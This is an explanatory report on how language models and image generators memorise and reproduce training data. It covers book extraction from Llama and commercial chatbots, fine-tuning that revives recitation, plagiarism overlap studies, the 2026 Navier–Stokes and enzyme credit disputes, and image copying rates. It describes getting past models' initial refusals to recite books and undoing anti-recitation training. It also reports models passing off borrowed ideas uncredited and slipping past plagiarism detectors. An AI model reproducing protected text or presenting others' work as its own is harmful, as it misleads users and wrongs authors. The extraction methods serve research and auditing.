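Popularity explains part of the difference between books, since popular books have more quotations and copies online, but it can't explain the difference between models of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of about 49% for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with about 4% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-weight model and 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. Capacity doesn't explain such differences either. Meta trained Llama 1 65B on about 1.4 trillion tokens, which gave it roughly ten times as many weights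 per training token as Llama 3.1 70B, yet it memorised far less of Harry Potter. How Meta prepared the data or trained the later model must have mattered more, perhaps including how often popular books were repeated.

Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2% even in Llama 3.1 70B, though many were above 10%. These proportions don't apply to Books3 as a whole, because Cooper and colleagues drew only half of the books at random. They chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta.

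High coverage also doesn't mean that someone could get a readable book out of the model. The test supplies 50 tokens of real text for every 50 the model has to produce, so anyone using it to copy a novel would already need half the novel. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to produce the Harry Potter book in one continuous run. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only the start of the first line, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and then fed it its own output. At each step they used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations and then outputs the best one, so there was no randomness.

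The result was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and italics. The program's only help was to insert the next chapter heading when the model stopped at the end of a chapter. Cooper and colleagues describe this as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

### Whole books from commercial models

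The Llama 3.1 70B model in this experiment lacked the training and filters that companies add to chatbots to prevent copying. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether four commercial models would also reproduce books. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so immediately, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first.

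Each run's score was its near-verbatim recall, the share of the book it reproduced in long, almost unbroken stretches. For the first Harry Potter novel, the best runs recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of one other book still in copyright and two in the public domain.

Most of the experiments recovered far less. Ahmed and colleagues tested eleven books still in copyright, and recall was 10% or lower in most cases. They had mainly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, so recall would probably have been even lower for a random selection.

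These figures measure how much text came out of each service, and the models may have memorised more. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% may reflect the refusal more than its memory. The researchers also used different settings for each model and didn't try to find the maximum they could extract from any of them, so the results can't be used to rank the four models by how much they had memorised.

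Ahmed and colleagues ran the experiments in August and September 2025 and told the companies, then waited 90 days before publishing in January 2026. By late November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its app. On December 9, the procedure still worked on some systems. Newer models have since replaced all four, and there seems to be no published test of this kind on models released in 2026. The newer Llama models memorised more than the older ones, but commercial developers may also have improved their safeguards, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to current chatbots.

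### What fine-tuning brings out

Companies can train a chatbot not to recite books, but that doesn't necessarily remove the books from its weights. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning makes models recite them again. Two members of the team, Jane Ginsburg and Tuhin Chakrabarty, had also worked on the experiment in which readers preferred fine-tuned imitations of famous authors. The researchers fine-tuned their models in much the same way, on summaries of an author's passages. They then gave each model summaries of a book that was not in the fine-tuning data and generated 100 answers for each passage.

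They did this with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 books, for a total of 243 book-model pairs. For 30 of the books, they fine-tuned the models on other books by the same author. For the other 51, they fine-tuned the models only on Haruki Murakami's work and tested them on books by 32 other authors.

Their main measure is also called coverage, but it differs from Cooper and colleagues' version. It is the share of a book's words that fall inside a match of at least five words with any generated answer. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.36%. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged about 35% for books by the authors they had been fine-tuned on and about 49% for books by the other authors. The highest scores were 85% to 90%. The longest unbroken passage copied in a single answer was more than 460 words.

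The prompts contained a summary and no continuous text from the book. Given a summary of Joan Didion's essay on self-respect, DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced more than 400 words of the essay. GPT-4o was given a summary of a dinner party in Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's *Americanah*. It invented much of the conversation, then repeated 200 words of the main character's speech about race and love almost word for word.

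### Why the 85–90% figure is in dispute

The long copies are solid evidence of memorisation, because a model could not reproduce 400 consecutive words of Didion from a summary by chance. The coverage figure is much weaker evidence, and the dispute over it matters because people suing AI companies want to cite it.

The first reason for doubt is that the measure counts five-word matches, which often occur by chance. For each of four books, the table compares coverage with the longest match in a single answer.

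| Book and fine-tuned model | Coverage | Longest match | Matches over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Never Let Me Go*, GPT-4o | 60.8% | 225 words | 117 |
| *Americanah*, GPT-4o | 38.5% | 212 words | 30 |
| *Normal People*, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.9% | 18 words | 0 |
| *Conversations with Friends*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.5% | 19 words | 0 |

*Americanah* and *Normal People* have almost the same coverage, but only the *Americanah* result includes passages long enough to pass the usual test. In 24 of the 243 pairs, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no answer matched its own passage for more than 20 words.

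The summaries also reveal some of the wording. Each was about half as long as its passage, and GPT-4o's instructions were to mention the characters and keep the sentences in their original order. On average, the summaries included 57% of the passages' proper nouns. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "Marta and Joel walked back to the harbour", and the summary says Marta meets her brother Joel and they walk back to the harbour. A model that has never seen the novel could easily write the original sentence, and the measure would count all eight words as memorised.

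Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this. Their program ignores any run of five or more words that also appears in the prompt. But the longest run the Marta sentence shares with its summary, "back to the harbour", is only four words, so the program would remove nothing.

They also checked whether summaries that kept more of the original wording led to more copying, and found almost no correlation. However, they measured copying by the longest match for each passage, not by coverage. The check therefore supports the claim that the long copies came from memory, but provides little evidence about the many short matches that make up much of the coverage figure.

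Among GPT-4o's matches of more than 20 words, 39.9% came from a different passage of the book from the one summarised in the prompt, so the summary can't have supplied their wording.

### Controls and what they leave open

An experimenter could measure how much coverage a model gets without memorising anything by running the whole procedure on books published after the model's training data ended. Cooper and colleagues used such books to check their method. Liu and colleagues used other controls instead.

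In one, they compared each book with the fine-tuned models' answers for an unrelated book. The average coverage was 11.1%, almost a third of the average for books by authors the models had been fine-tuned on. The true baseline is probably higher, because these answers came from summaries of another story and couldn't pick up the first book's characters or plot. Two unrelated published books, compared directly, had an average coverage of 0.9%. Much of the 11.1% probably comes from having 100 answers per passage to search for a match.

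In another control, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on simple machine-written stories and tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. GPT-4o's coverage rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, although its longest match stayed at 18 words. They regard these gains as marginal and conclude that real literature triggers the recall, since fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami. But if 19.4% is marginal here, a similar score elsewhere can't be good evidence that a model has memorised a fifth of a book.

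Fine-tuning on Woolf could raise coverage in two ways. It might help the model recall books it has memorised, or it might make the model better at turning a detailed summary into literary prose, which would produce more short matches by chance. Only recall can explain copies of hundreds of words, but both may contribute to the shorter matches.

The highest scores are still evidence of memorisation, despite the controls. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest coverage in the machine-written control, at about 28%, and part of that was probably real recall, because its answers included a 64-word copy. A score of 85% is so far above this that most of it probably comes from memory. Scores between 20% and 40% are much harder to interpret without the lengths of the matches.

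Liu and colleagues also report that the three models' scores have a correlation of at least 0.90 across books, which they attribute to similar training data. That is plausible, particularly since more popular books had higher scores. But the three models received the same summaries, which could explain some of the correlation. A summary that gave away a lot of wording would have raised all three scores.

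### Where the copied books came from

If web pages quote a novel often enough, a model might memorise long stretches of it without being trained on the book itself. To test this, Liu and colleagues searched for the longest copied passages from each book in two collections of web text, with 3.7 and 4.5 trillion tokens. About 90% of the very longest passages had no exact match, but most of them turned up when the search ignored capitals and punctuation. With that looser search, only about 13% of the copied passages longer than 150 words were still missing.

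The researchers also found that 80 of the 81 books are in Books3 or Library Genesis, another collection of pirated books. They conclude that some of the models were probably trained on whole pirated copies. They acknowledge that this evidence is circumstantial, because none of the three companies has published a full list of its training data, and the two collections don't contain the whole web.

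### Fragments and whole books

Even if Liu and colleagues' 85% coverage were accurate, it would be very different from the 95.8% that Ahmed and colleagues recovered from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ahmed and colleagues started from the opening words and got the story in order. Liu and colleagues combined matches from 100 answers per passage, and those matches are scattered among text that isn't in the book.

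Across the 243 pairs, the models generated more than 24,000 books' worth of text. At OpenAI's prices, GPT-4o's share would cost roughly $11,500, or about $140 per book. Anyone reading one of the novels this way would also need a copy of it, both to write the summaries and to pick out the matching pieces and put them in order.

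## Do language models plagiarise in ordinary use?

People usually ask a chatbot for something like a letter, a tutorial or a film review, and often use the answer as their own work. AI developers have responded to complaints about copying by saying that models rarely regurgitate training data unless someone sets out to make them do it. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim with ordinary requests.

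### Counting matches with the web

The team assembled 3,696 prompts for 15 writing tasks, such as travel posts, satire, encyclopaedia articles and recommendation letters, and gave them to 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. None of the prompts was designed to extract training data. The companies had not disclosed their training data, so the team searched ten terabytes of web text, collected up to March 2022, as a substitute.

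For each character in an answer, a program found the longest string containing it that appeared exactly in the web text. The overlap rate is the share of an answer's characters that fall inside matching strings of at least 50 characters (about eight to ten words). The program discounted any text the model could have copied from the prompt.

The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Aerni and colleagues found similar rates in 72,839 conversations between real users and older chatbots.

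A 500-word answer has about 3,000 characters, so an overlap rate of 10% means about 300 of them match something online. Those 300 characters could be six stock phrases scattered through the answer or one copied paragraph. The rate is the same in both cases, but only the copied paragraph would normally count as plagiarism.

### Why short matches prove little

A rough calculation shows how easily short matches arise by chance. If ordinary English carries about 1 bit of surprise per character, a particular 30-character string has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. Ten terabytes of text contain about 10¹³ places where the string could start, so we would expect to find it about 9,000 times.

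For a 50-character string, the expected number of matches falls to about 0.009. But if the string is slightly more predictable, at 0.8 bits per character, it rises to about nine. A 50-character threshold therefore sits close to the border between coincidence and copying. For 100 characters, chance matches are practically impossible at either rate. (Researchers who extract books usually require 50 tokens, or 150 to 200 characters.)

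Aerni and colleagues found a 30-character match in nearly every text, whether a person or a model wrote it. Some of the 50-character matches were distinctive, such as a fragment about the frequency of microwaves that appears on only a handful of web pages. Others were phrases anyone might write, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse".

Long matches, which are much better evidence of copying, were rare. About 2.5% of the models' texts contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000. At that rate, a service that answered a million such requests a day would still produce about 100 answers with a match of at least 1,000 characters. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on Nginx, a program that serves web pages. A few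 answers consisted almost entirely of long snippets from several existing sources joined together.

The kind of writing affected overlap more than the choice of model did. Explanatory writing had 3 to 10 times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopaedia articles averaged more than 27%. Half the short stories written for a Reddit forum's prompts had no 50-character match. There are fewer sensible ways to explain how to configure a server than to tell a story, so some of this difference would exist even if the models had memorised nothing.

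To see how much memorisation contributed, the researchers asked the models for news articles about real events from before and after each model's training data ended. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events. The overlap for later events presumably comes from the stock phrasing of news reports, since the training data couldn't have included coverage of those events. Each group had only 20 prompts, so the ratio is approximate, but the comparison is good evidence that a large part of the overlap comes from memorised text.

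### Do people do the same?

Aerni and colleagues compared the models' output with human writing on three of the same tasks: short stories and explanations of difficult subjects by Reddit users, and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb. They used only human texts posted after the models' training data ended.

The median overlap rate for human writers was zero on all three tasks, while the models' medians went up to 7.5%. The human average for film reviews was over 7%, despite the zero median. Of the 135 reviews with an overlap rate of at least 80%, the researchers found that 101 repeated older IMDb reviews and 21 repeated reviews from other sites. The most blatant plagiarism in the comparison therefore came from ordinary people, although most people's text had no match, unlike most models'.

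The researchers regard the gap between people and models as a lower bound, because people who copied from the web raised the human figures. However, the human writers were mostly amateurs writing informally, and their slang and typing errors make exact matches less likely. A chatbot writes in the standard, correct English that fills much of the web, so some of the gap may reflect that difference in style.

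*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) compares models with professional authors. Its program checks how much of a text can be rebuilt from snippets already on the web, counting near matches as well as exact ones. For each snippet length, it finds the share of words that no matching snippet covers. It adds these shares across a range of lengths to get the text's "Creativity Index", which is higher when less of the text matches snippets on the web.

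The professional authors' index was on average 66.2% higher than the models'. Training a base model to be an assistant lowered the index by an average of 30.1%, consistent with the evidence that such training narrows what a model produces.

Lu and colleagues search a smaller collection than Aerni and colleagues do and count shorter runs of words, so many of the individual matches must be coincidences. But coincidences affect novelists and chatbots alike, so a large difference between the two groups can be informative even when no single match is. The index measures unusual wording, not creativity, so a page of random words would score very well and a plain, original argument might score badly.

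Both studies cover models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may copy more or less. The prompt also affects how much a model copies. When Aerni and colleagues added an instruction not to reproduce existing text, the average overlap rate for Meta's Llama 3.1 models fell from around 16% to around 6%, and the rates for the GPT and Claude models fell by at least 3 percentage points. Some answers still contained copied passages of 600 to 700 characters. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7, which makes the model's choice of words more random, made almost no difference.

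How much of this is plagiarism depends on what deserves credit. Nobody needs to credit a cliché, and few programmers expect credit for a standard configuration file, but Wikipedia's licence requires anyone who reuses an article to credit it. The models also reproduced quotations from interviews and films, sometimes omitting or misnaming the speaker. A user who passes on such a passage is unlikely to know that it is a copy.

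### Borrowed ideas

To catch ideas that a model has reworded, Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for similarities between existing work and 50 research documents written by language models. Experts in earlier tests had instead judged whether machine-written ideas seemed new and feasible.

The experts concluded that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased existing work, with a method that matched it step by step, or borrowed significantly from it. These 12 documents didn't acknowledge their sources, and they got past the plagiarism detectors built into the systems that produced them. In separate experiments, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model plagiarise ideas on purpose, and automated detectors were poor at catching it.

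A plagiarism detector could miss a copied idea that is described in different words. For example, a paper might describe training a small network to predict which examples a large one will get wrong, then spending most of the training time on those examples. A language model might generate a proposal for a "difficulty gate" that "routes compute towards anticipated failures". The two descriptions share no distinctive phrase to search for, so a reader would have to know the paper to recognise its idea in the proposal.

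With only 50 documents, the true share is uncertain. If they were a random sample, it would probably be between about 14% and 37%. The experts could also have missed an obscure source or, because their job was to find similarities, seen borrowing where two groups had taken the same obvious next step.

The 24% also covers only machine-written documents, so it doesn't show that models borrow more than people do. To compare them, the same experts could examine 50 proposals by doctoral students mixed with the machine-written ones, without being told which were which. They would probably find many adapted methods in the students' proposals, since most research builds on earlier methods. The more important comparison is how often models and students fail to cite the work they adapted.

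### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, the question of borrowed ideas arose over the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best known in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. The official statement has four versions. Proving A or B would show that the flow always stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can stop being smooth when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

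Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, developed the approach of using an outside force to cause a blowup. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, built on it with the help of several language models. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster says he and Alpöge obtained a blowup with smooth forcing for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, on August 15. They hadn't yet published it when OpenAI began its own attempt.

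Buckmaster says that by September 3, Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had reached OpenAI. He became suspicious on September 6, when OpenAI told him that its proof used an outside force, because he knew of almost nobody else working that way. He had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. He says he asked OpenAI twice whether it had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer about training. But he wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, didn't know whether the company had used his data, and was not accusing anyone. He has called for an independent investigation.

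OpenAI gives its version in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On September 1, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Separate groups of agents received the four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Nearly 100 agents then found a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force, a different result from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. The agents' Euler result persuaded the company to move agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 had a proof on September 5.

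OpenAI announced its proof 12 hours after the pair announced theirs, according to Quanta Magazine. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it, and that it contacted them only after its own proof was complete. It recognises their priority on the forced Euler result.

Nobody disputes that a rumour started OpenAI's effort, but people disagree about whether anything more specific reached the company. Knowing that the forced versions were promising would have narrowed four versions to two, which is only 1 bit of information, and OpenAI says it tried all four anyway. A hint about how to construct the force could have helped far more.

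The similarity between the proofs is hard to interpret. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches seemed to be different, which Buckmaster disputes. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* helps to explain the disagreement. It reports that OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck told a press briefing that the company's Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's, but that the full Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs.

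Some similarity would be unsurprising even without a leak. Anyone trying to prove version C or D has to find a suitable outside force, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which probably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. If the agents used those papers, they and Buckmaster may have drawn on the same published source. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, but mathematicians usually credit earlier work in a proof's references.

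The model might also have learned from Buckmaster's drafts in training. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, while people with personal accounts can opt out. Live Science couldn't establish which kind of account Buckmaster had. OpenAI began training the new model on August 28, after the pair's August breakthrough, so the dates alone don't rule out that the drafts were in its training data. If he put the same drafts into Codex repeatedly, the repetition would also have made the model more likely to memorise them.

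OpenAI first said that data from the pair's use of its products, stripped of identifying details, was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule it out. A day later, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the company told *The New York Times* it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system in any way. Those two months include the August breakthrough, so the denial covers the most important period. It doesn't cover his earlier drafts, and outsiders can't check it without access to OpenAI's records.

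### The CRISPR-like repeats

Two weeks later, Anthropic faced a similar dispute over a discovery in biology. It had said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude made the find "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching DNA databases. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template, then picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them.

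One report concerned an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Anthropic says Claude appears to be the first to notice the gene beside it and a long row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says he had already found the same thing. In the Spanish news report *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026), he says he described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude. According to Recul, he also kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account and told CNN that the two findings were "essentially the same". He doesn't allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says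 he can't show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more human direction and earlier research than the word "autonomous" implies.

Mestre wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations with Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. Anthropic denies this, but Mestre has stopped using Claude.

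Independent rediscovery is easier to believe here than in most disputes about ideas, because the repeats were already in the DNA for both Mestre and Claude to find, and a long row of regular repeats is conspicuous. Claude was looking for unusual features, so this system probably had a much higher chance of getting a report than the roughly 0.6% it would have had if Claude had picked 20 of the 3,500 candidates at random.

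Mestre's explanation is also plausible. If the scientists' first prompt directed the agents to reverse transcriptases, or to repeats beside them, they had already made an important part of the discovery. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six people who wrote the paper are senior molecular biologists. A short prompt from such a person can draw on years of experience.

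### Telling the explanations apart

In both disputes, the overlap has several possible explanations, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What we would expect to find | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of training data | The drafts in the data, from before training ended | Train a copy without the drafts and repeat the task |
| Information from people or prompts | Hints in prompts, staff messages or web pages the agents read | Have outsiders read the dated records |
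| Independent rediscovery | No trace of the drafts in the data or the records | Repeat the search in isolation and count how often the idea appears |
| Uncredited borrowing | A source that contributed to the result, and no citation | Compare the records with the list of references |

Recalling an idea or getting it from a tip can also involve uncredited borrowing. If OpenAI's agents had read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers and the proof cited them, that would be ordinary scholarship. The same proof without the citation would be plagiarism, whether or not the company knew where the idea came from. A researcher who independently rediscovers a result hasn't plagiarised, but whoever found it earlier still has priority.

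Retraining a large model without one user's drafts would be very expensive. A cheaper test would use the probability method that researchers have applied to books. With the owner's permission, a company could compare the probability its model assigns to passages from the drafts with the probability it assigns to similar passages that never left the owner's computer. A large difference would be strong evidence that the model had trained on the drafts. Finding no difference would prove much less, because a model could learn a draft's central idea without memorising its sentences.

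The similarities that best reveal copying are those the subject doesn't require. Suppose half of independent attempts at the Navier–Stokes problem would use an outside force, compared with 90% of attempts by people with a tip. Finding a force in the proof then favours the tip by less than two to one. Now suppose both proofs contain the same unnecessary constant, which would appear in 1% of independent attempts and half of copied ones. That favours copying by 50 to 1. Mathematicians could look for such details by comparing OpenAI's proof with the pair's drafts.

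In the enzyme dispute, the repeats can't show copying, because everyone who examines those viruses will find the same ones. It would be better evidence if both analyses contained the same mistake, or the same arbitrary cut-off for deciding which enzymes belong to the family. Recul notes that nobody outside can yet compare the two bodies of evidence, because Mestre hasn't published his. Dated copies of his drafts could show whether he made the finding first. Only Anthropic's prompts and records could show whether any of his work reached the agents.

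## How often do image generators copy their training images?

Published copying rates for image generators depend heavily on how similar researchers think two pictures must be for one to count as a copy of the other. A program can find copied text by looking for identical strings of characters. Copied pictures are harder to find, because a generator almost never reproduces every pixel of a training picture exactly, and most people would call a slightly darker or slightly shifted version the same picture.

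### Three ways to compare two pictures

The simplest method compares pixels. If each value in a picture runs from 0 to 1, the distance between two pictures is:

distance = √(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two pictures' values at the same position, and d is the number of values in each picture. Identical pictures have a distance of 0, and if every value differs by 0.1, the distance is 0.1. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) counted a generated picture as a copy if it was within 0.15 of a training picture. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02, and the generated copy of Ann Graham Lotz's photograph was 0.031 from the original.

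Pixel distance can be large between pictures that look the same and small between unrelated ones. Shifting a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The distance is then 1, the maximum, although nobody could tell the two pictures apart. But two unrelated photographs of a clear blue sky have a distance near 0.

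Nasr and colleagues ran into the second problem with CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 tiny training photographs. Even at a threshold of 0.05, nearly all the pictures counted as copies were blue skies and green landscapes. So they switched to a relative test, which counts a picture as a copy only if it is much closer to one training picture than to the next closest ones. A generated sky 0.06 from its nearest match failed this test because many other training pictures were about as close. Another picture passed at 0.07 because almost all other training pictures were more than 0.2 away.

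The second method compares features, the lists of numbers a neural network produces from pictures, much as embeddings are produced from text. SSCD, a network built to detect copies, learned to give a picture nearly the same list after someone has altered it. Its similarity scores are close to 1 for copies. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, tested ten such networks on ten collections of pictures. None was best on all of them, but SSCD did best on average when the copied part sat inside an otherwise different picture.

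A single score for a whole picture can still hide a copied part. Suppose a quarter of a generated picture copies a training picture exactly, with a similarity of 1, and the rest has a similarity of 0.1. The average is about 0.33, which looks like no copying. Somepalli and colleagues also tried comparing the lists in pieces and keeping only the best match. This finds a copied object in a new scene, but it also tends to match pictures that merely show the same sort of thing.

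The third method is to have people compare the generated and training images. This works well for near-identical photographs, but people disagree about partial likenesses. Somepalli and colleagues call the level of similarity required for copying subjective, and they published their results without a fixed cut-off so that readers could judge.

### One model, two very different rates

Both teams tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, and their results differ by a factor of about 60.

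Somepalli and colleagues took 9,000 random captions from the training data, generated a picture from each, and searched 12 million training pictures for the closest match. About 170 of the generated pictures, or 1.88%, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5. Some repeated an object and its background exactly, while others reused only the background. When a prompt included the words "Canvas Wall Art Print", about 20% of the pictures contained the same sofa from the training data.

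None of the 9,000 generated pictures matched the training picture whose caption the team had used as the prompt. When the model copied, it copied a different training picture, so users can't tell from their prompt which picture it might copy.

The true rate could be higher than 1.88%, because the 12 million pictures searched were less than 0.6% of the training data. The model reproduced Munch's *The Scream*, which the search could not have caught because the painting was not among those pictures. The rate could also be lower, because 0.5 is a fairly loose threshold and captions from the training data may trigger copying more often than ordinary requests do. Somepalli and colleagues note that nobody has a standard sample of typical prompts, and that experienced users often include phrases that are common in the training captions, such as "35mm" or an artist's name.

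Nasr and colleagues looked for copying among pictures that appear many times in the training data, where they thought it was most likely. To find these pictures, they used a network called CLIP to turn each of 160 million training pictures into 512 numbers, and treated pictures with very similar numbers as duplicates. They then generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most repeated pictures, 175 million in all.

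To find the copies, the researchers relied on the fact that different starting static normally leads to different pictures. If at least 10 of the 500 pictures for one caption were almost identical, their program flagged them. Plain grey backgrounds could make unrelated pictures seem alike, so the program divided each picture into 16 tiles and judged how alike two pictures were by the tiles that matched worst. The researchers then compared the flagged pictures with the training data. They found 94 copies within a distance of 0.15, and checking the 1,000 most suspicious pictures by eye raised the total to 109.

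That is 109 out of 350,000 captions, or about 0.03%, even though the team chose the most promising captions and tried each one 500 times. The two studies probably differ mostly because they counted different things. A sofa that reappears under a different painting each time would count as copying for Somepalli and colleagues, but the other team's program would miss it, because the tile with the painting never matches.

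At least 1,090 of the 175 million generated pictures were copies, or about one in 160,000, because the program needed at least ten near-identical outputs to flag each of the 109 training pictures. Dividing 109 by 175 million gives one in 1.6 million, which is too low because it counts each copied training picture only once. If all 500 attempts at each of the 109 captions produced a copy, the rate would be about one in 3,200. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) notes that prompts of this kind can return near-identical copies even when the random seed changes, which makes the higher rate more plausible.

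### Repeated pictures and unusual ones

Nasr and colleagues also tested Google's Imagen and some small models of their own, and searched for the pictures least like the rest of the training data.

| Model | Where the team looked | Copies found |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 350,000 most repeated pictures | 109 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10,000 most unusual pictures | 0 |
| Imagen | 1,000 most repeated pictures | 23 |
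| Imagen | 500 most unusual pictures | 3 |
| 16 small models trained on CIFAR-10 | About 1 million pictures generated without prompts | 1,280 |

Imagen's 2.3% copying rate for repeated pictures isn't directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's 0.03%, because the Imagen test covered only the 1,000 most repeated pictures, where copying is most likely. If most of Stable Diffusion's 109 copies came from its own top 1,000, its rate there would be higher than Imagen's. The unusual pictures allow a fairer comparison, and Imagen copied more of those. The researchers suggest this is because Imagen has more weights and trained for longer on fewer pictures.

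The three unusual pictures that Imagen copied each appeared only once in its training data, so a picture doesn't have to be repeated for a model to memorise it. Repetition still makes memorisation much more likely. Most of the pictures that Stable Diffusion copied had at least 100 near-duplicates, although the search was biased towards such pictures. Somepalli and colleagues found that the training pictures that generated images matched most closely appeared 34 times on average, compared with about 12 times for a random training picture.

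Of the pictures that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, 17% showed products for sale and 14% were logos or posters. About 35% had an explicit copyright notice that restricted their use.

The table also mixes two kinds of rate. The 1,280 CIFAR-10 pictures are about 2.5% of that collection's training pictures, and a photographer can use this rate to judge how likely it is that someone could extract a given picture. Somepalli and colleagues' 1.88% is a share of outputs, and a user can use it to judge how likely a new picture is to contain something copied. A model could have a low rate of the first kind and a high rate of the second if it had memorised only ten pictures but produced them constantly.

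### What has changed since 2023

Developers have responded by removing repeated pictures from the training data, which seems to have reduced the copying of whole pictures. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) calls such copies "much rarer" in newer models trained this way, so it tests Stable Diffusion 2.0 only for a different kind of copying.

In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) uses the term "template verbatims" for generated images that reproduce most of a training picture but change part of it. Webster extracted training pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4, and found that models still produce template verbatims even when developers remove repeated pictures from the training data. This is probably because pictures that share a template are not duplicates. If a thousand adverts show the same sofa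 under different paintings, a program that removes duplicates could keep them all, and the model would still train on the sofa a thousand times.

Rates for newer models are hard to find. According to *Finding DoRI* (2025), Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public list of prompts that trigger copies (500 prompts), so researchers can't run comparable tests on others. Much recent research therefore still studies this 2022 model. These studies also tend to use a stricter SSCD threshold, 0.7, so their results can't be compared directly with the 1.88%.

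*Finding DoRI* also tests deleting the weights that seem responsible for copying. After the deletion, the original prompt no longer produces copies. But when the researchers adjusted the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, the output closely resembled the training image again after only ten adjustments. As with language models that refuse to recite a novel, stopping the output doesn't necessarily remove the work from the weights.

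Outsiders have even less information about commercial generators. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier extraction methods relied on aids such as known captions or access to the training set, and companies like Midjourney publish neither. There seems to be no published copying rate for any commercial image generator released in 2026.

People also train small add-ons for image generators on a few dozen pictures, and a low copying rate for the finished generator wouldn't cover these. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger add-ons memorise more strongly, and that copying part of a picture is harder to detect and prevent than copying all of it.

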